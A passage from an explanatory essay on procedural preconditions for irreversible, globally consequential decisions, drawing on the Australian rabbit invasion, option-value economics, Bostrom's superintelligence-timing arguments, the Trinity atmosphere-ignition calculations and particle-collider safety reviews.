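# Procedural preconditions for irreversible decisions with global consequences

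## What makes a decision irreversible and global, and what a precondition does

A procedural precondition is a step, such as a review, a vote or a trial, that a party must complete before it may act, whatever it thinks of the action's merits. For example, a company that feels sure of its drug must still run trials and wait for the regulator's approval. Preconditions are harder to get right when an action would change the world for everyone and nobody could undo it, because the procedure then has to work the first time, and often across borders.

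The release of wild rabbits in Australia in 1859 is an early case, on the scale of one continent. Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, asked his family in England to send rabbits for him to hunt on his estate. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the invasion from historical records and rabbit genomes. Twenty-four rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years there were thousands, and in 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year and reached the west coast by 1906, the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal.

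Austin needed nobody's permission to release rabbits in Australia. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that many people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought it a good idea. He reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm. Australians have since tried rabbit-proof fences and deliberately released the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits (University of Cambridge, *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*). The rabbits are still there, and Alves and colleagues cite an estimate that they cost Australian agriculture $200 million a year.

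### Degrees and kinds of irreversibility

For practical purposes, a decision is irreversible if it cannot be undone at a tolerable cost within a relevant time. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, because acts differ in how much it costs to return to something like the earlier state. In a strict sense, every act is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that time runs one way, so an afternoon of tennis instead of work is gone for good. A rule against irreversible acts in the strict sense would therefore forbid everything.

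*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) breaks the degree of irreversibility into three variables: how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Its scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. The effects of Austin's rabbits are long-lasting and expensive to revoke. Whether the losses can be replaced depends on which ones are counted, since a farmer can buy feed to replace grass, but a lost native species has no substitute.

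"Within a relevant time" also requires choosing a time scale. The UN's climate panel, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), calls a changed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take significantly longer than the change itself took. This definition suits carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, but it works less well where people can repair the damage. The loss of a house that burns down in an hour would count as irreversible, though a builder can put up another. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) found two senses in use. A change can be irreversible relative to human time scales while still reversible over longer ones, or it can be final in every sense, as extinction is. Some influential climate studies use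 a "political" horizon of under 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000, so damage that heals in three centuries is irreversible only on the political horizon. Of the 91 papers that made substantial use of these terms, about three quarters didn't define them, so a legislator who borrows the word from the science does not get a usable threshold with it.

Some irreversibility is physical, as when a species goes extinct and no amount of money can bring it back. Economic irreversibility involves sunk costs, meaning money that nobody can recover once it is spent. Sunstein gives the example of capital investment to improve a factory. If the owner learns a year later that the improvement was a mistake, the owner can still change course but cannot recover the money.

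Political irreversibility is harder to picture, because laws and rulers do change. Its extreme form is lock-in, in which later people cannot change something such as the ruling values or institutions. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from the research group Forethought, asks what would happen if an artificial general intelligence enforced a constitution exactly as its drafters intended. The US Supreme Court's readings of the Constitution have drifted since its drafters died, but an AI faithful to the drafters' intentions would keep to them. The essay also suggests that politics has stayed reversible largely because people die and their successors disagree with them. Digital minds that never age and copy themselves perfectly would remove this limit on entrenched power. These scenarios are conjecture about systems nobody has built, and they assume that the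 enforcing AI itself stays stable and unchallenged.

None of this makes irreversibility a sufficient reason for a procedure. The loss of a wisdom tooth is irreversible, Sunstein notes, and nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. The harm has to be large too. (Economists have a further reason to care, option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.)

### Global reach

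An action has global reach when its effects, or a credible risk of them, fall on people in most or all countries, including people who had no part in the decision. The rabbits' effects were not global because an ocean stopped them from spreading further. Bostrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical action that would have global effects. Twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and lowers the average global temperature by almost a degree, affecting people in every country. This mismatch between national authority and global effect distinguishes global decisions from merely big ones.

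Several real decisions combine wide reach with effects that would be hard or impossible to undo:

- releasing a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread itself through a wild population;
- cooling the planet with aerosols, as in the hypothetical case;
- bringing Martian rock and soil to Earth, where the worry is that something in it might be alive;
- launching nuclear weapons;
- building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks;
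- settling space, and deciding who may claim what there.

### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

Waiting can also be irreversible, as it was for the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a 3.5-gram bat that lived on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) gives the dates. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline. By 2006 the population had fallen by over 80 per cent in about a decade, and scientists urged the environment minister to capture the remaining bats for captive breeding. In January 2009 perhaps 20 were left, and researchers warned that without an emergency rescue the species would be gone by June. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species first, although people had known how to keep such bats for over 40 years, and then set up an expert group. The group recommended capture on 28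 June, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August searchers found one bat but could not catch it, and the last call was recorded on 26 August.

Martin and colleagues concede that the species may have been doomed anyway, and they are not disinterested, since they worked on the management of the animals they write about. Still, each of those steps (getting advice, running a pilot, convening experts) looks sensible alone, and together they amounted to a decision that nobody had openly made. Martin and colleagues contrast this with the case of the orange-bellied parrot. State governments were responsible for action on the ground, but they and the federal government recognised a single recovery team as the body that recommended what to do. When an analysis in March 2010 predicted extinction in the wild within three to five years, the team called for immediate action, and time-critical work,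 including the capture of new founders for the captive flock, began within a day.

Acting and not acting can also both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use to limit climate change may push countries towards nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. A procedure that considers only the dangers of the proposed action is therefore biased against it.

### Bans, advice and liability

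Unlike a permanent ban, which rules out an action whatever anyone later learns, a precondition rules it out only until certain things have happened and leaves open whether it should then go ahead. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a condition that nobody could ever meet is effectively a ban.

Advice also leaves the answer open, but the actor can ignore it. The bat's case shows how little advice can achieve. Scientific societies wrote to the minister as early as 2005, but the people who knew most about the animal had no power to act. The US National Environmental Policy Act falls somewhere in between. A federal agency that wants to build a road through a pristine area must first write an environmental impact statement, which has to cover any irreversible commitments of resources. Sunstein reports that courts have insisted that the statement come early enough for officials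 to consider the effects before they make those commitments. The statement is a true precondition, but a favourable finding is not, so the agency may still build the road if the finding is unfavourable.

Liability after the fact is the main alternative to preconditions, and it works better for most activities. People can act without waiting for a permit, but they must pay for any damage they cause, which gives them a reason to take care. This works when the damage can be traced to whoever caused it and the defendant can pay.

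Liability stops working when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. No grazier's estate, for example, could have covered the $200 million of damage that rabbits did each year. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets plans a project that will earn it $1 million and carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, a hundred times the gain. But the firm can lose at most $50 million, so its expected liability is 1 per cent of that, or $500,000, and the project looks profitable. Compulsory insurance raises the amount that can be recovered, but insurers' assets are also finite.

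Liability also requires a defendant, a surviving plaintiff, and proof of who did what. Lack of proof alone would have defeated a claim against Austin. When Alves and colleagues did their genetic work, a rival genome study still supported the view that Australia's rabbits came from several independent introductions. Alves and colleagues found that 57 of 62 mainland rabbits fell into one genetic group spanning thousands of kilometres, which supports a single source, but their analysis appeared 163 years after the ship docked. After the worst outcomes on the list above, there might be no court. Even where a court can order a remedy, Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never be able to tell whether it was enough.

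### The five parts of a procedure

Any binding procedure of this kind has to settle five things:

1. The trigger is the rule that decides which actions fall under the procedure.
2. The evidence is what someone must show, and how convincingly.
3. The approval rule fixes how many of those consulted must agree: any one, a majority, a supermajority or all. An approving body, a person or an institution, then declares the preconditions met.
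4. The default determines what happens if nobody either declares the preconditions met or formally rejects them.
5. Enforcement is whatever stops or penalises a party that goes ahead regardless.

Suppose there are four villages around a lake, and one wants to release a foreign carp to eat the weed clogging its harbour. The villages have an agreed procedure. Its trigger is the release of any living thing that could breed in the lake, so it applies to the carp but not to a new rowing boat. For evidence, the village must keep carp in a closed pond for two summers and publish what they ate and how many young survived. The approving body is a council with one delegate from each village, and three of the four must vote yes. If the council has not voted within a year of the pond report, the default is that the carp stay in the pond. For enforcement, a warden holds the only key to the pond. Enforcement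 has to come before the release because a fine afterwards would leave the carp in the lake.

A bad choice in any one part can undermine the other four. If silence counts as consent, the carp village can get its way by keeping the council from meeting. If all four villages must agree, one that earns its living cutting weed can block a harmless fish forever. If the applicant picks the pond, it might pick one too cold for carp to breed in, and two summers of data would be useless. Without the warden's key, the vote would be only advisory because nothing would enforce it.

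### The trigger problem

The easiest way to avoid the lake procedure is never to trigger it. Suppose the village buys carp that the breeder sells as sterile. Sterile fish cannot breed in the lake, so the trigger does not apply and nobody tests the breeder's claim. If one fish in a thousand is fertile, a shipment of 10,000 contains about ten that can breed. The pond trial, which the village was allowed to skip, would probably have revealed this.

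The same problem would have arisen in 1859. If Victoria had required a review only for species new to Australia, Austin's rabbits would have been exempt, because five domestic rabbits had come to Sydney with the First Fleet in 1788 and people had kept and moved rabbits around the settlements ever since. A rule covering every release of any animal would have included Austin's rabbits, but also every sheep a farmer turned out, and officials who approve hundreds of harmless cases tend to stop reading them closely. Alves and colleagues argue that wild ancestry set Austin's rabbits apart. The earlier rabbits were mostly tame stock, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, and most had died out or stayed put. New pasture and the killing of predators may also have helped the invasion. A reviewer in 1859 could have known little of this and could have cited seventy years of mostly harmless introductions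 in Austin's favour, so it is not obvious that a review would have stopped him.

A trigger for review can be too narrow to catch the dangerous case or so broad that it covers everyday actions, and either way someone has to classify each action before anyone has studied it. The party proposing the action usually knows most about it but also has the strongest motive to call it routine, while an outside official has less motive to do so but knows less. A list of named organisms or techniques is easy to apply but omits anything new. A trigger based on a property, such as the ability to spread, does cover new things but requires a judgement every time. US policy on risky pathogen experiments has had to choose between these approaches. A quick first screening, with a full review only for doubtful cases, seems to be the natural compromise, though it still depends on someone asking the right question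 at the screening. Adding the word "irreversible" to the trigger helps little on its own because, as Sunstein shows, almost any act qualifies if described narrowly enough.

Omissions are even harder to cover because a procedure needs an event to trigger it, and there was no application to let the pipistrelle die out that could have triggered one. A procedure for inaction has to tie the duty to decide to something else, such as a set date or a fall in the population below a set number. An official must then either order the rescue or refuse it in writing.

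## The value of waiting and what delay costs

While a review lasts, the world goes without whatever good the action would do. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out when such a delay is worthwhile, and the economist Claude Henry published much the same result in the same year. If an act is irreversible and people will know more about it later, a positive expected value is not enough to justify acting now. The expected value of acting now must also be higher than that of waiting and then choosing with better information.

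Suppose an action has a 0.6 chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 0.4 chance of causing a loss of 120. Acting now is worth 60 − 48 = 12, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. Now suppose that a year's study would reveal which outcome to expect, but that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. The actor would go ahead if the study predicted the good outcome, and otherwise would drop the plan and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, which is 42 more than acting now.

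The net value of waiting, 42, is the expected harm avoided, 48, minus the expected benefit lost to delay, 6. Only the part of the benefit lost to delay counts against waiting, because an actor who waits still gets the rest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the same comparison from a model of land development, where the developer should go ahead at once only if the first period's profit exceeds the expected loss that waiting would avoid.

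Acting now is sometimes better than waiting, even when the act is irreversible. If the chance of a good outcome were 0.95, acting now would be worth 89 and waiting only 85.5. (The two are equal at a chance of about 0.92.) This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who say in a passage quoted by Fisher and Hanemann that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the analyst then weighs against the costs in the usual way. Their argument is therefore narrower than the precautionary principle, which in its stronger versions puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act.

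Fisher and Hanemann wrote to correct another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused two quantities. The first, quasi-option value, is what the information is worth to someone who waits. It is 48 in the first example, since waiting without learning anything would be worth only 6. It can never be negative, because people can ignore news that doesn't help them. The second is the net advantage of waiting, which is 42 in the first example. It is negative in the 0.95 case, because waiting loses 9.5 through delay and the information is worth 6.

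The value of waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it follows from averaging alone, because choosing after new information arrives is on average at least as good as making the best single choice beforehand. He also shows that the environmental version is formally the same as a firm's option to postpone building a factory, which in turn resembles the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Replacing uncertain benefits with their averages hides this value, and Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts had done so.

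### How good the review has to be

Real reviews make mistakes. Suppose the review in the example is right with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. An actor who follows its verdict gains 90 if the review approves a good action and loses 120 if it approves a bad one. The expected value is 54*q* − 48(1 − *q*), or 102*q* − 48. Waiting for the review is better than acting now only if *q* exceeds about 0.59.

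| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | 12 |
| Wait and follow a review that is always right | 54 |
| Wait and follow a review that is right 80 per cent of the time | 33.6 |
| Wait and follow a review that is right 59 per cent of the time | about 12 |
| Wait, then act whatever the review finds | 6 |
| Wait, then drop the plan whatever the review finds | 0 |

The last two rows show a review that approves every action and one that approves none, and both are worse than having no review at all. The 59 per cent threshold would rise if delay caused greater losses or the possible harm were smaller. For an unprecedented action, *q* is also hard to estimate because the reviewers have no record of earlier verdicts to check.

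Suppose the action would also protect people from some outside danger that could strike during the review, as cooling the planet might protect them from extreme heat. Acting now is then better than waiting for even a perfect review if the expected loss from that danger exceeds 42. A 10 per cent chance of losing 420 would put the expected loss exactly at that limit. For a review that is right 80 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 21.6.

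### Where the learning comes from

If the actor waits a year, learns nothing and then acts, the result is worth 6, half the value of acting at once. In this example, delay is worthwhile only if the actor can learn something in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis accordingly treats the chance to gather new information as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, gives one other reason to delay, that the action itself may improve with time, for example because engineers make it safer. It also warns that a delay can miss the window in which an action would have worked.

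The Australian minister wanted a trial before any rescue of the Christmas Island pipistrelle. The trial fails this test because keepers could have learned little new from it.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Freeman pointed out that people can sometimes learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development. They give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They think such cases are less typical when the uncertainty is about environmental damage. A biologist, for example, can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

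Even where learning requires acting, the amount of action needed may be small. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how quickly information arrives as development increases. If the first well reveals nearly everything, the company doesn't need to drill fifty to find out. An applicant who says "we can only find out by doing it" therefore still has to show how much they need to do. This matters a great deal for something built to spread by itself, because a small release may not stay small.

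### When better information does not favour caution

The prospect of learning does not always count against an irreversible act. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who are equally uncertain today but expect information of different quality before their next choice. For an all-or-nothing act, he found, as Arrow and Fisher would predict, that anyone who should wait when expecting poor information should also wait when expecting better information. The result also held for a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now.

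Expecting to learn more can lead people to take more of an irreversible action now. For example, a person living off savings may expect to learn something about future investment returns. Spending is irreversible, so the saver has a reason to keep more money to take advantage of the news. But better information also improves the saver's prospects on average, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the second reason outweighs the first for people who strongly prefer steady consumption, so the prospect of learning makes them spend more.

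Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it gets news about the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. A firm that expects more informative news orders fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but may order more if they cannot.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the firm is not an exception. When workers cannot replace machines, ordering more machines gives the firm more flexibility, because a large stock lets it produce either a little or a lot. They accept that the saver is an exception, but call it a special one. In their simulations, it comes from the saver's reluctance to shift consumption between periods rather than from risk aversion. Two of the three had helped build the theory they were defending, and their argument about the firm depends partly on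 redefining flexibility. Still, the new definition seems reasonable, since a firm values its machines for what it can make with them.

The dispute matters little for a nearly all-or-nothing act, such as starting a gene drive that would spread through a whole species, but it matters more when the choice is how much to do. A society deciding how fast to use up a limited resource is in roughly the saver's position, and expecting better science does not by itself mean it should use less now.

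### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued against delay twice, on very different grounds. His "Astronomical Waste" (2003) concerns people who might live in the far future. While humanity stays on Earth, the energy of other stars, which could support enormous numbers of people, goes unused. Each year of delay in developing the technology to reach those stars therefore means that a vast number of people never live.

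This sounds like an argument for haste, but Bostrom came down on the side of safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says the earlier paper showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Suppose humanity's future would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years costs 1 per cent of it, and so does one extra percentage point of extinction risk. On this view almost any delay that buys real safety is worth having. (Proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its values before making its largest choices, lean on similar reasoning.)

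In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive now, not future generations, which shifts the argument from waiting toward acting sooner. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery could be fatal, but the disease is fatal too. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. It might also reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

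In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent. The figure of 1,400 years is a guess about medicine that doesn't yet exist, but even if life expectancy rose only to 60 years, launching would still raise it on average at any risk below about 33 per cent.

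These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, so they count against a permanent ban but are of little use in judging a temporary review. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, waiting is often the best choice in his model, typically for a few years when the initial risk is substantial. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. It is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk is extremely high and there is no progress at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

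At a constant death rate that gives a 40-year life expectancy, 2.5 per cent of people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when that year's research cuts the risk by more than two percentage points. But the actual death toll is 62 million a year, about 0.75 per cent of a world population of over eight billion. At that rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough. The simple version of the model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay about threefold.

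Bostrom concludes that for many settings it is best to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors he had not covered also affect which timeline is best overall. The main one is existential risk to future generations, which could outweigh the rest by the reasoning in his 2003 paper.

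The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself, and only he dies if the operation fails. A launch would put everyone at risk, including a healthy ten-year-old who could wait decades and an eighty-year-old who could not. Averaging over both does not determine whose preferred date should be chosen.

The harm from delay also varies enormously between cases. Bostrom's argument has force because successful superintelligence might save most people now alive. Leaving Martian rocks on Mars for another five years would mean losing some science but probably no lives.

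### Does the argument prove too much?

Every large change is irreversible to some degree, and people nearly always know more later. Critics of delay conclude that the argument from option value would have favored postponing the Industrial Revolution in eighteenth-century Britain, along with most other progress, and if they are right, the argument is flawed.

The objection works against the general advice to keep options open, which applies to every act if irreversibility is taken in Sunstein's strict sense. But the arithmetic in the example favors waiting only when the loss that can't be repaired is large enough. If people could repair most of the damage from a bad outcome, reducing the loss from 120 to 20, acting now would be worth 52 and waiting 54, so the advantage of waiting would shrink from 42 to 2. If repairs reduced the loss below 15, acting now would be better. *The Odd Notion of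 "Reversible Investment"* finds that when investment is fully reversible, uncertainty has no effect on when a firm should invest.

The Industrial Revolution also fails the requirement for a source of learning. No study in 1780 could have predicted how factories would affect wages, cities and the climate. People learned by building them one at a time, and a town could see how its neighbour's mill had turned out before building its own. Building factories did not alert people to the accumulation of carbon dioxide until much later, but a pause in 1780 would not have revealed it either, unless people had developed climate science in the meantime.

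The argument supports a compulsory wait only when the possible harm is large and hard to repair, people will learn something by waiting, and the delay does little harm by comparison. Most large changes fail to meet at least one of these conditions. A weakness of this argument is that someone has to estimate the possible harm, how much people would learn, and the harm from delay.

### Deciding how to decide

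Nobody has good numbers for the largest decisions. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) starts from an extreme version of this problem. If most of the expected value of any choice lies in its effects on the far future, and people usually have no idea what those effects are, then it seems that nobody can choose rationally about anything, even about when to get up in the morning.

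They argue that gathering evidence first is not a general solution, because it is also an act with unknown long-run effects. Assigning precise probabilities anyway makes the choice depend on whether an early start has a 1 in 10¹⁶ or a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe, a difference no human can judge. They also consider using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Depending on the decision rule, this permits nearly everything, forbids nearly everything, gives no verdict or gives an implausible one.

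Their answer is to ask how to decide instead of what to do, which is a question of what the economist Herbert Simon called procedural rationality. A man who buys the right shares because voices in his head told him to has made a good choice by a bad procedure. People can often tell which procedure suits a decision without knowing which option is best. For example, someone with a billion dollars to give away should collect a lot of evidence and model the long-run effects in detail. Someone with $500 to give should hand the decision to a larger organisation if possible. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should collect no evidence and choose quickly.

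Simple rules save effort and are sometimes more accurate. A forecast of how many miles a car will last tends to get worse if the model includes the driver's weight, because the model can then fit chance patterns in the data.

The billion-dollar case suggests that an irreversible global act deserves a demanding procedure, since far more than a billion dollars is at stake. But Thorstad and Mogensen distrust complicated models because they have many variables, assumptions that no data constrain, and forecasts that nobody can test, and models of unprecedented acts have all three problems. High stakes therefore justify detailed modelling in exactly the cases where it is least reliable. One response would be a simple fixed requirement, such as a contained trial before any release, which doesn't depend on a forecast of the next thousand years. This goes beyond their proposal, and they think that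 well-resourced decision-makers can probably do better with detailed models.

Their argument concerns how one agent should make a decision, and it gives no party authority over another. The donor with $500 hands over the decision voluntarily. A government could follow all of their advice, study a gene drive carefully, decide in favour and release it over its neighbours' objections.

They come closest to supporting a binding check with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. If the man could make himself temporarily mad, it would be rational to do so, because threats don't work on someone who cannot respond to them. So it can be rational to adopt a procedure that will produce irrational decisions. Someone might accept a binding review for a similar reason, knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong answer, although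 the man in Parfit's case binds only himself.

The case for binding others needs a different basis, and incentives provide one. Suppose that a firm would collect a fifth of the benefit in the worked example and bear a twentieth of the harm. Acting now is then worth 9.6 to the firm, and waiting for the full truth is worth 10.8. If the chance that a rival moves first and takes the whole benefit exceeds one in nine, the firm does better by acting now, even though waiting is still worth 42 more to the world as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another forum post, similarly found that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A rule of thumb won't hold back a firm in this position, because the firm has reasoned correctly about its own interests. A check that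 bound only this firm would not help much either, since the rival could still go first.

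## Showing that the risk is small enough

Any binding check needs a standard of evidence. When an action might destroy everything, reviewers cannot try it many times and count the failures, so they have to use what they already know to argue that the risk is small enough. Physicists faced this problem before the first atomic bomb test, and again when they built two large particle colliders.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

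In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. They were wondering whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release far more energy. Edward Teller, one of the group, then asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb went off in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also react and release energy. If the first reactions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, they might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) notes that the physicists also considered nitrogen reacting with the hydrogen in water vapour. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, discussed the episode in a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity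 and the End of Earth*.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, and in 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602.

Nuclei all carry positive charge and repel each other, so they react only when they collide very fast, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. The reaction products share their energy with the nuclei and electrons around them. Electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes, and the hot region cools. The reaction can spread only if it supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

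Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates and found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed the worst case, in which nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Under that assumption, the ratio of losses to gains fell to low single figures at the highest temperatures they considered. But according to the report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much. With bombs of that size, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and drain even more energy from them.

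Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler version of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb heats the air or water around it to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most important reactions take millions of years. Stars keep burning because their heat escapes slowly, whereas a small volume of hot water would lose its heat almost at once. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions in water would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace what was lost. Bethe added that the elements common in air and water are also common in stars, which would have used them up if they burned easily.

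The physicists were right by a wide margin. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in 1979 that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times more deuterium than the oceans contain.

It is less clear how much they could have shown a reviewer on 16 July 1945, when they set off the first bomb in the Trinity test. LA-602 is dated thirteen months later. Wellerstein has found a reference to an unpublished report of 1943 but has not seen it, so he cannot say how closely the two arguments match. LA-602 itself ends by mentioning the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and calling for more work. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. (He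 was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the contrast.)

### Compton's threshold

Compton reportedly set a limit on the risk he would accept. The evidence is a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to the passage quoted by Inside Science, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Buck's wording supports three in a million, but Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats Horgan's figure.

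It is doubtful that Compton ever set such a limit. The sentence is Buck's paraphrase, and it fits badly with Compton's quoted words in the same article, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. When H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". Time reported that Bethe had once been more guarded, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller said in a recorded interview on Web of Stories that later measurements and calculations had improved the assurance from one in a million to "one in many trillions". Numbers of roughly this size may therefore have circulated, but Teller was speaking decades afterwards and named no document.

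The limit, if it was real, was generous. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing the danger against a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. Bethe also recalled that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, Compton set the limit without having read the evidence.

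### The collider reviews

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven, near New York, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists could not rule this out from theory alone, because their models disagreed about whether strange matter is stable and what charge it would carry. They turned instead to evidence from nature, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call the cosmic-ray argument:

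1. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Moon and other bodies, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce.
2. If such collisions could set off a disaster, they would already have destroyed the Moon or the stars.
3. The Moon and stars are still there, so the chance of disaster per collision must be tiny.
4. Multiplying that chance by the number of collisions planned for the machine gives an upper limit on the total risk.

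The second step has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits stationary matter, so anything it creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass through the Moon without reacting. Two beams that collide head-on can leave a slow product, which is more likely to react. Dar, De Rujula and a colleague addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy those stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. They calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year that RHIC ran.

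Critics found mistakes after publication. Ord and colleagues report that in 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out errors in how different versions of this paper, and Brookhaven's own safety report, stated the probabilities. These may have been typesetting errors, but an official who read the wrong exponent would still misjudge the risk. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a deeper problem. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Their corrected limit was below 10⁻¹² a year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but the reviewers could not have known that in advance.

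For the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the main worry was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for thinking the LHC safe changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black holes would immediately evaporate through Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

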